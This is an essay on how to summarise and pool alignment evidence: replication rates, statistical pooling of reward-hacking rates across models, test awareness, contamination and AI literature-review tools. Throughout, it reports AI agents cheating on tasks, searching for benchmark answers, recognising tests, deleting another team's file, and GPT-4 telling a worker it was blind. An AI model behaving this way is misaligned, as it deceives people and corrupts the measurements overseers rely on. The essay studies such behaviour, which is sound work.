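Alignment researchers seem to repeat one another's experiments much less often than writers repeat stories about them. As part of a proposal for stricter standards in the field, Navaie tried to measure how often researchers repeat experiments. The registered plan is to have two people code each of at least 30 alignment papers. So far Navaie has published a pilot of ten papers, coded alone: four on training with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on the inner workings of models and one on robustness.

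| What the paper contained | Papers (of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8 to 68.7% |
| Enough disclosure for outside scrutiny | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| A citation of independent verification | 0 | 0 to 27.8% |
| A real discussion of limits or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6 to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. This is compatible with a practice found in more than a quarter of papers, so Navaie goes too far in arguing that even the upper limit of 27.8 percent shows that the practice "cannot be common". If one alignment paper in five cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain none about 11 percent of the time. For zero cases in n papers, Navaie's formula gives an upper limit of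 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which depends only on sample size. Zero out of 30 would lower the limit to 11 percent.

The interval also assumes that the ten papers are a fair sample and that the single coder made no mistakes. The measure counts only replications that a paper cites, so it misses those done after publication, which is when most are done. To count later replications, a researcher would have to follow citations forwards from each paper.

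The pilot's other figures depend just as much on which papers were sampled. Four of the ten papers reported worst-case results, and all four were on safety testing or robustness, where worst cases are the subject. The 40 percent is therefore the share of papers in the sample on those two topics. With two more papers on safety testing and two fewer on human feedback, it would probably have been 60 percent. Navaie calls the results indicative and not claims about the whole field, which is a much better description than "cannot be common".

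Still, if replication is as rare as the pilot suggests, that would matter a great deal. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that when a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments, only 36 percent gave a significant result in the same direction, and the effects were about half the original size. Alignment research differs from psychology, and rerunning a test on a saved model is easier than recruiting new volunteers. But if nobody reruns the test, summarisers have only the first result to use.

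The 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes the model hiring a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it was blind. The *New York Times* later reported this in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not the model, had suggested TaskRabbit, and that the researcher did the browsing because the model could not. Outsiders can't check how much the researcher prompted the lie, because the full transcript isn't public. The model may still have come up with the lie itself, but the popular version suggests it showed far more initiative than it did.

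Qualifications are usually the first thing to disappear in a citation chain, though the original papers often include them. Nine of Navaie's ten papers discussed their limits. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a widely cited post on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise when it was being tested. The post opened with a warning that the analysis was less rigorous than the group's papers, but later writers could cite the finding without that warning.

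Even careful critics make mistakes when they summarise results. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models hints to the answers and checked whether the models admitted using them. They write in one passage that the models mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases, but in a later one that the models failed to mention it in 20 to 30 percent of cases. The two passages contradict each other, and a reader who cited only the second would report that the models usually mentioned the hint, when the first implies they usually did not.

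### The case for narrative summary

Alignment researchers have two good reasons to keep using narrative summaries, even though selection can enter at many points.

Speed is one reason to use less thorough summaries. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review relied on a search from 2023, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the August risk report on 20 October. Even the *International AI Safety Report* could include late news. Writing on the first edition finished in early December 2024, and before publication Bengio added a note on test results that OpenAI had just announced for o3. A developer about to release a model, or an official deciding whether to object, can use an imperfect summary this month, but a thorough one next year would come too late.

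Someone also has to exercise judgement when studies are few and unlike one another. When the question is whether one particular model has hidden aims, there may be nothing to average, only some tests that the model might have recognised as tests, a few incidents and a company's monitoring records. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, which was more useful to readers than a score would have been. Someone counting verdicts would have recorded them as agreeing with the company and lost the warning that the low risk depended on the models staying weak.

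But judgement is also hard to check. METR's November reviewers reported that much of the evidence they saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. A narrative summariser can't remove that uncertainty but can show readers where it came from, and this need not slow the work. Jurkovic and colleagues needed only two short paragraphs to say which document they had read, what access they had lacked, who could have vetoed the review and what had changed before publication.

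## Pooling alignment experiments across models and dates

Narrative summaries work best when there are few results to count, and there are now many on reward hacking. Companies, a government institute, academics and volunteers have published rates of cheating by AI agents that range from 0 to 95 percent, depending on the study. A review team that combines these rates has to explain why they vary so much, because an average would hide the variation.

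### Setting the question

The team first has to decide what the percentage will measure. Its protocol should fix the exact model version and settings, the scenario the agent works in, the behaviour that counts as cheating, and the comparison. For example, the team could ask in what share of runs a named version of an agent breaks the rules of a task to get it marked as done, without being asked to cheat, and how that share compares with other versions in the same scenarios.

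The settings of an experiment include the wording of its prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a summary published by the research institute MIRI, reprints the results of a 2025 METR experiment. With the original prompt, agents cheated in 80 percent of runs. The figure was 70 percent when METR added "Please do not reward hack" and 95 percent when it asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. All five figures in the experiment are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 runs per prompt. If so, the difference between 80 and 95 percent is only three runs, which could easily be luck. Even so, a reviewer extracting one number for "METR, 2025" would have to choose among the five.

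Teams also count different behaviours. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or that the rules forbid, and counts attempts whether or not they succeed. The security company Gray Swan uses a wider definition. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent caused harm but completed its task, so a review limited to reward hacking in the narrow sense would exclude the scenario.

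The choice of denominator matters as much. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software faults. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If half the runs succeeded, that would be about 32 percent of all runs.

### Choosing sources and filling in the data sheet

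Requiring peer review would exclude most of this evidence, so the team needs a different test. A source could qualify if it names the model version, describes the scenario, and reports how many runs there were and how many involved cheating. Preprints, system cards and forum posts can all qualify.

The preprint *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The forum post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* covers tasks on which an agent could cheat only by doing serious harm and evading oversight. Three models cheated on more than half of these tasks and five on fewer than a tenth.

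System cards are useful because the developer and an outside team may have tested the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a model that Gray Swan also tested. The review team should mark results from system cards as the developer's own.

Some large collections do not show how often a behaviour occurs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. That is a share of complaints, and the number of sessions without a complaint is unknown. The complaints can still help a team choose scenarios. For example, destructive actions are almost three times as common in them as reward hacking.

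The team should use Rogero's summary to find studies, then take the figures from the originals. It should do the same with news reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one model cheated in 0.8 percent of Gray Swan's scenarios. This can't be a share of scenarios, because there are only 25 and a single one is 4 percent. The original source, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives the share of runs, averaged over the scenarios.

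The data sheet has a row for each combination of model, scenario and team, with the number of runs and the number with cheating. It also records the items in the VERSIO-AI checklist and the test date, so that readers can judge claim currency. A condensed version, with one row per source, looks like this:

| Source | Models | Scenarios | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 20 | 25 ordinary tasks | Runs with cheating | 0.8 to 62.8% |
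| AISI | 5 | Cybersecurity tasks | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8 to 14.1% |
| Thaman | 13 | Multi-step tasks with shortcuts | Exploits | 0% at the lowest |
| METR, in Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of one test set, MirrorCode | Attempts to cheat | About 80% |
| Cursor, in Rogero | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Successes that used a known solution | 63% |

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists AISI's five rates of attempted cheating. The highest was GPT-5.4's, at 67 of 475 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 17 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6 percent is not clearly lower.

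### Appraising each test

Medical tools for judging risk of bias are of limited use here, since alignment experiments have no patients to randomise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a better starting point. It audits the construct validity of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

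The audit began with 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences, of which 2,189 matched the keywords. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Only 16.0 percent of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, so about four benchmarks in ten had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often lacked one, as with "harmlessness".

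Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist: define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. For tests of cheating, the hardest parts are measuring nothing else and choosing representative tasks.

A test of cheating can easily measure ability as well. An agent that is too weak to find the flaw in a scoring program will look honest, so a low rate for a weak model is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were stronger. Cheating can also go undetected. AISI checked its AI monitor against cases that people had identified, but the monitor may still miss some, so AISI calls its rates lower bounds. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods with human review: hidden extra tests,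 an AI judge and a check for edited test files. The AI judge did very well on clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. A monitor that looked only at an agent's written reasoning would do worse because, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of the cases where it cheated.

The tasks in cheating tests are unrepresentative because designers build in opportunities to cheat, so the resulting rate doesn't measure how often agents get such opportunities at work. The problem also occurs outside alignment research, since Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

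The checklist is a guide to questions and should not be used as a score. When two experts rated the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The audit also covered only conference papers up to 2024, so it left out system cards and company trackers, which provide much of the evidence on cheating.

Gray Swan does reasonably well on the remaining parts. It keeps its test items private and reports confidence intervals. It pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it sells private tests to AI developers.

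### Why one average misleads

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. Five of the rates from its reward hacking test are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The average is 25.3 percent, but each of the five models differs from it by more than 17 points. A company that relied on this average to predict how often its agent would cheat in such situations would greatly overestimate the rate for the first three models and underestimate it for the other two.

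The five also come from the two ends of a ranking of 20 models. Others are much closer to the average, including Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 14.1 percent. News reports tend to name the best and worst performers, so a reviewer who collected rates from the news would get a similar set, with a gap in the middle that does not exist in the full data.

A writer who compares only two models can support almost any story about a trend, even with correct figures from the same test. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had a cheating rate of 14.1 percent. Of two models from November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 18.6 percent. Cheating therefore appears to have either fallen or risen over the four months, depending on which November model the writer chooses.

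The same problem affects studies of whether more capable models cheat more, and Rogero found that their results conflict. Cursor reported that cheating generally increases with capability, except in OpenAI's GPT models. Another test found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception, and a third found less cheating in more capable models. AISI saw no clear trend and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. If that is right, each team's result depends on which developers' models it included.

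### A multilevel model

A multilevel model is a way to keep these differences in the analysis. It extends the random-effects meta-analysis described earlier, which has one source of variation between studies, to several sources at once. Here the team would write:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × date + model + team + scenario

In this formula, p is the chance that an agent cheats in one run. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which converts a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 12 percent becomes about −2 and 0.8 percent becomes about −4.8. Without this step, the model could predict a cheating rate below zero.

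| Term | Meaning | What the team needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| α | Log-odds for a typical model, team and scenario at a chosen starting date | Runs from many models |
| β × date | Change in the log-odds for each month of later release | Several release dates for each developer |
| Model | How far one version lies above or below what its date predicts | Many runs of each model |
| Team | Effect of a team's prompts, tools and strictness in counting | Two teams that tested the same model |
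| Scenario | How strongly a scenario tempts agents in general | Several models tested in the same scenario |

The model, team and scenario terms each come from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance. The three variances show how much of the disagreement in the literature comes from differences between models, teams and scenarios. If the scenario variance is the largest, developers should worry more about where they use an agent than which one they buy. The method also pulls extreme results based on few runs towards the average, so a model that cheated in two of three runs does not get an estimate of 67 percent.

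Researchers already fit such models to AI tests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, use them to separate the sources of variation in test scores and to estimate how hard each question is. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Readers who care only about Gray Swan's 25 scenarios can treat its figures as the first type of measure. A buyer cares about all scenarios of that kind, so the differences between scenarios add to the uncertainty.

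#### When the terms cannot be separated

The present evidence may not be enough to estimate this formula. AISI's five rates average 11.0 percent, but none of its five models is among those whose Gray Swan rates appear above, and each team wrote its own scenarios. If AISI's rates are lower than Gray Swan's, the reason could be the models, the tasks or the way each team counts, and no calculation can determine which.

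If both teams tested one model in common, an analyst could use it to estimate how AISI's results would translate to Gray Swan's test. Suppose the model cheated in 10 percent of AISI's runs and 20 percent of Gray Swan's. The log-odds differ by 0.81, so the analyst could add 0.81 to the log-odds of each AISI result, and GPT-5.4's 14.1 percent would correspond to about 27 percent on Gray Swan's test.

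That adjustment assumes the change of test affects all models equally, which may be wrong. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its software tasks. On AISI's security tasks, it cheated second most often of five models, behind GPT-5.4, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The team can add a term for each pairing of model and scenario, but then it needs several runs of every pairing.

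The date term is also unreliable. In the forum post on fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each cheated on fewer than 10 percent of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.0, released between them, cheated on more than 50 percent. A linear trend over release dates would miss this rise and fall. Results within scenarios can be just as uneven. In another forum post, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, results on the four scenarios changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt.

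#### What to expect from the next model

The Gray Swan figures allow a rough calculation without team or scenario terms, because one team tested every model on the same scenarios. The calculation below also leaves out the date and uses 12 of the 20 models, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.

On the log-odds scale, the average of the 12 is −2.0, which corresponds to a cheating rate of about 12 percent. The standard deviation between models is 1.7 and the standard error of the average is 0.49. With 12 models, the multiplier t is 2.20, so the prediction interval is:

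−2.0 ± 2.20 × √(1.7² + 0.49²)

Converted back to percentages, this range is about 0.3 to 87 percent, so a developer could see almost any result when testing the next model. It is a poor forecast, but it accurately reflects how little a buyer can infer about a new model from the results for other models.

The interval is probably a little too wide, because most of the eight missing models lie in the middle and part of the spread is chance variation in each model's own result. A team could also narrow it by adding a term for the developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest rates. The forecast for their next models would then be lower than for a newcomer's, provided neither company changed how it trains its models.

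A statistical model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a multilevel model of agents' success rates, with terms for the task, the agent's underlying AI model and the software around it. The paper tests this multilevel model by predicting each observation from all the others, and the predictions match the average difficulty of each task almost perfectly. But those other observations include the same tasks and AI models. To test forecasts for a new AI model, an analyst should leave out every run of one AI model and predict its success rate from the runs of the others.

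### When a test finds no cheating

One of the 13 models Thaman tested, a version of Claude, had an exploit rate of 0 percent. It would be easy to summarize this as "this model does not cheat", but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cheating in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

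(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent never cheats in 300 runs, its true cheating rate could still be about 1 percent, and at 10,000 such tasks a day it could cheat on 100 of them. (The limit from Navaie's formula for zero cases, given earlier, is 1.3 percent because the formula uses a stricter standard.) Showing that a rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 runs with no cases.

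Results of 0 percent also cause trouble in the synthesis itself, because their log-odds are minus infinity. Some analysts drop these studies, which removes evidence that an agent behaves well. It is better to fit the multilevel model to the counts, such as 0 out of 300, and treat them as chance outcomes of a low rate. This is one reason the data sheet needs the number of runs as well as the percentage.

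A finding of zero cases applies only to the scenarios tested. According to Rogero, a key finding of Thaman's is that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. A reviewer should therefore write "no cheating in 300 runs of these tasks" and name the tasks.

### Three obstacles

#### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each run is independent. Suppose a team runs ten scenarios 30 times each and sees no cheating. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the team has only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the cheating rate is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

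Real agents are somewhere in between. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the limit is about 14 percent. When no run contains cheating, the team can't estimate ρ from the data and has to use a value from models that sometimes cheat.

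Agents that work together pose a more serious problem, because one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat, as Vaid showed. The unit of analysis should then be the group, so a thousand agents sharing one record may count as a single observation.

#### Models that recognise tests

An agent that can tell it is in a test may behave better than it would in deployment. The post on fine-tuning says this may have affected its results, which would make the rates below 10 percent too low. The rates could also be too high, since an agent might cheat more freely in what it takes to be an artificial exercise. A multilevel model cannot correct for this. If every team's scenarios look like tests, all the estimates will share the same error, and the interval around the pooled estimate will not account for it.

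A team could run pairs of scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look. If the rates differ, the scenario term should record realism, and the team should give more weight to the realistic version. Matching rates are only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

#### Tests that leak into training data

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data for later models. Leaked answers can make an agent look more able than it is, while leaked descriptions of the test and of good behaviour can make it look more honest than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the related point that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

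Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test. This is one form of what NIST calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Looking up an answer is cheating under some rules and ordinary research under others, so the data sheet should record whether the instructions forbade it.

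Bean and colleagues advise keeping some test items unpublished, checking for signs of contamination, and adding to the test a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that people can later search for. Gray Swan keeps its items private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot inspect them to judge whether the definition of cheating is fair.

### Rereading old papers or rerunning old tests

A team that works from published papers can use only what the papers report. These results cover models that developers have since withdrawn, which makes them valuable for studying trends, but they also reflect every difference in prompt, scenario and scoring between teams. Rerunning old tests on new models lets a team hold these constant and supplies the shared AI models that the multilevel model needs. A sensible plan is to take past results from the papers and rerun a few of their tests to connect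 the studies.

#### Shared tools and formats

Rerunning a test is much easier if the original team wrote it for a shared tool. AISI's Inspect framework lets a team write a test once and run it on many models. Gabor and colleagues used one of Inspect's standard agents to test many models for cheating. But a standard agent may be weaker than the product a developer sells, so the data sheet still has to record the software around the model.

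Results also need a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results came in 31 formats. The team wrote converters that turn the output of Inspect and other tools into one kind of record.

*Every Eval Ever* gives an example of why this is needed. Different teams have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same test of general knowledge, which they ran with different software. *Every Eval Ever* keeps both results and shows which software produced each, so a later analyst can model the difference instead of guessing which score is right.

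Several of the fields provide information that a synthesis of cheating rates needs. Each record lists who ran the test and whether they developed the model, which supplies the team term. It also marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default, and indicates whether a high score is good or bad. Records can also include the full transcript of an agent's run. With transcripts, a reviewer could recount cheating in every study under one definition, which isn't possible from published percentages alone.

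The format alone cannot make two tests comparable. The database accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results, so many old entries will lack details analysts want.

#### What it costs

Batzner and colleagues say that large analyses of existing results can take weeks of data cleaning, and that rerunning whole leaderboards is extremely expensive. Synthesising evidence on one behaviour takes far less time and money. Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so it needs at least 125 runs per model, or 2,500 for 20 models. At an assumed $3 a run, 20 models would cost $7,500 and each new model would add $375. The synthesis team could update its analysis when a frontier model is released, as a living review team might. Gray Swan already tests each new release.

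Checking the results takes longer than producing them if people read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 2,500 transcripts would take about 417 hours to read, more than ten working weeks. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests, and warns that this slows down reliable results. For comparison, Arksey and O'Malley's review of 204 studies took three people six months, or nearly 3,000 hours. The 417 hours do not include writing the scenarios, but a team that reruns existing tests has few to write.

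To show that a model cheats in fewer than 0.1 percent of runs, a team would need about 3,000 independent runs with no cheating. At the same assumed prices, those runs would cost $9,000 and take 500 hours to read, and the next version of the model would require the same again.

Automatic detection of cheating can remove most of the need for people to read runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a well-known set of coding tasks by planting flaws that agents can exploit and automatically detecting when they do. This avoids relying on human readers or AI judges, which can both make mistakes. However, the check catches only cheating that uses a planted flaw. A team could use it on every run and have people read a random sample to estimate how much other cheating it misses.

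## AI tools that search, screen and summarise studies

Reading takes up most of the time in a literature review, as it does when people check agents' transcripts for cheating, and AI tools can now do much of it. They are good at screening out irrelevant papers, worse at extracting findings from the rest, and worst at judging how much to trust those papers. Most published tests of these tools used models that developers have since replaced, so this evidence is becoming outdated.

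*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) is itself a living review. Its team searched in April 2025 for AI and partly automated tools used in living reviews, and planned monthly updates for a year. The first version came out in 2026, at least nine months into the planned year of updates. It covers 24 studies and 34 tools. Eighteen of the tools help with searching and screening, 20 with data extraction and assessing risk of bias, and 10 with synthesis; some do more than one of these jobs. Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, helps to publish an update, a stage that most of the 97 covid-19 reviews never reached.

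Nine of the 24 studies measured recall, the share of relevant papers that a tool finds, and the mean was 96.24 percent. Eight measured precision, the share of the tool's selections that are relevant, and it ranged from 0.2 to 100 percent. The two measures have to be read together, because a tool that accepted every paper would have perfect recall. At a precision of 0.2 percent, a reviewer has to read an average of 500 selected papers to find one that is relevant. Three studies measured efficiency, and in one a tool cut the time spent on each abstract by 45.9 percent.

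*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) examined errors, drawing on 19 studies that compared generative AI with people on the same task. The search was run in January 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and Claude 2, so the results are now out of date, but they give a baseline.

| Task | Type of error | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
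| Searching | Relevant studies missed | 68–96% | 91% |
| Screening | Relevant studies excluded | 1–83% | 28% |
| Screening | Irrelevant studies included | 0–29% | 10% |
| Data extraction | Wrong entries | 4–31% | 14% |
| Risk of bias | Wrong judgements | 10–56% | 27% |

The studies treated the human answers as correct, so when a model was right and the people were wrong, the disagreement counted as the model's error. Some researchers also adjusted their prompts during the test to improve performance, which would make the models look better. There was little evidence on how long the work took. In one study, people spent 644 minutes searching and ChatGPT took five, but ChatGPT missed 95 percent of the relevant papers.

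### Searching

AI search had improved by the summer of 2026, at least on one topic. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested five AI tools against a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The human reviewers had found 102 articles that use the phrase. In July and August 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of them. Claude Opus 5 found 15 as a coding agent and 7 through its web interface. Together, the five tools found 57.

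The two coding agents then searched again after one of the researchers logged in to a university library. Codex found 82 articles and Claude's agent found 79, so much of the shortfall was due to access and not to the models' ability. The login gave the agents access to subscriptions but also got them past websites that had been blocking them, and the test cannot separate these two effects.

Paywalls should matter less in alignment research, where so much of the work is free to read. But the Spanish plume was easy to search for because it has one name, so the tools only had to find an exact phrase. Alignment researchers use several names for related problems, as in the split between safety and ethics vocabulary, and a tool that searches for one name will miss papers that use another.

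### Screening and data extraction

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, followed one review of literature-review automation from screening to data extraction. The review's search had returned 42,981 records. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open-weight models, and the models' screening scores rose by 28.8 percent when the prompt spelled out what to include and exclude. A group of models voting together found every relevant record in the test set and cut the number that people had to read by about 90 percent.

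That perfect score is based on at most 52 relevant records, so by the rule of three the true miss rate could have been about 6 percent. A later check suggests it was at least that high. Zabaleta and Lin read 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had rejected and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the rejected records would include about 147 relevant ones, compared with the 1,767 that the models found. Recall would then be about 92 percent, though an estimate based on two records is imprecise and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 99 percent. At 92 percent, the models would have missed about 8 percent of relevant records, which is still fewer than the 13 percent that single human screeners missed in the trial that Page and colleagues cite.

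On full papers, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, again missed no relevant papers, and 91 percent of the papers it accepted belonged in the review. That is only slightly better than accepting every paper, which would have been right about 86 percent of the time because 172 of the 200 papers in the annotated sample belonged.

Data extraction was much harder. The strongest models gave the right publication year for 97 percent of papers, but none recovered more than 30 percent of the results that people had recorded, or more than 25 percent of the limitations. The information they did extract was often correct, with precision of up to 92 percent for results. A reviewer would therefore see a mostly accurate table with no sign that most of the results and limitations were missing. In a run through all the stages, Llama 3.3 70B got every field right for four of the 33 papers that reached extraction.

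The missing limitations matter most, because writers already drop qualifications first when they cite one another. However, Zabaleta and Lin tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on the four simpler fields. The 30 and 25 percent figures therefore describe open-weight models that were well behind the frontier. They chose open-weight models so that others could rerun exactly the same version later, which meant testing less current models.

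Newer models copy text very reliably but are worse at judging what an article is about. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the same 102 articles. All 201 quotations from GPT-5.6 Sol (in Codex) and Claude Opus 5 matched the articles word for word, while Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that really discuss the Spanish plume. But of the 84 that mention it only in passing, Claude wrongly put 40 percent in the same group and Codex 79 percent. A scoping reviewer who relied on such labels would greatly overstate how much research exists on a subject.

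### Drawing conclusions

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. They asked 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment, and the models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4 percent. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores are also out of date.

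The pattern of errors may persist even as the models' scores change. Models did worst when the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain, because the models tended to choose a definite answer. DeepSeek V3 matched 92 percent of conclusions when every study agreed with the review and 41 percent when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't question weak studies. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the team decided whether a study agreed with the review by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. The 92 percent figure therefore comes from questions that the model could already answer from a single study. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstracts of the rest.

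Al Kalbani and colleagues found similar overconfidence in models more than a year newer. Three tools each wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles, and two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which. Both experts gave every tool higher marks for accuracy than for insight. The second expert's averages were 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but one tool still claimed "absolute consensus".

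Another error would have been very hard for a non-expert to catch. One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air, but in the original 1968 definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had accurately summarised a mistake made in several of the articles, much as a writer repeats one by citing later papers without checking the original.

This test also has limits. The prompt penalised unsupported statements and gave no credit for interpretation, which probably made the syntheses duller and more cautious. Each tool ran only once. One of the two experts had led the original review, and the two gave the same score only 24 percent of the time and ranked the tools differently. Their rankings are therefore weak evidence, though their agreement that all three tools lacked insight is stronger.

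### Fabricated and retracted references

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported in January 2026 that 17 percent of 5,514 citations in 50 recent surveys of AI research led to no traceable work, based on an automated check. That figure is a poor measure of how many references are invented. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* and presents it as a re-audit of the references.

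The breakdown in the January version shows that the 17 percent greatly overstates the rate of invented references, mostly because of faults in the checking software. İlter attributed 737 of the 939 "phantom" citations to text that the software had garbled while reading the files. Only 48, fewer than 1 percent of all the citations, resembled no real paper. İlter also picked the surveys by their titles, without checking whether their authors had used AI to write them.

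Fabricated references are a smaller but real problem. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that does not exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate was higher in review articles (16.7 per 10,000) than in other papers (10.6), according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. İlter counted references rather than papers, so the two audits can't be compared directly.

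Topaz and colleagues also used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors, and validated the method on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the audit gave too little detail about its methods. Her concern is reasonable after İlter's experience. If the 500 records were a random sample of references, even a perfect result could not rule out an error rate as high as 0.6 percent, which is higher than the fabrication rate.

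*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), a position paper, argues that surveys in AI research that were apparently written by AI miss influential work, cite obscure papers and repeat one another, often in nearly the same words. It gives examples but doesn't estimate how common these problems are. An umbrella reviewer who included several such surveys would be counting almost the same text more than once.

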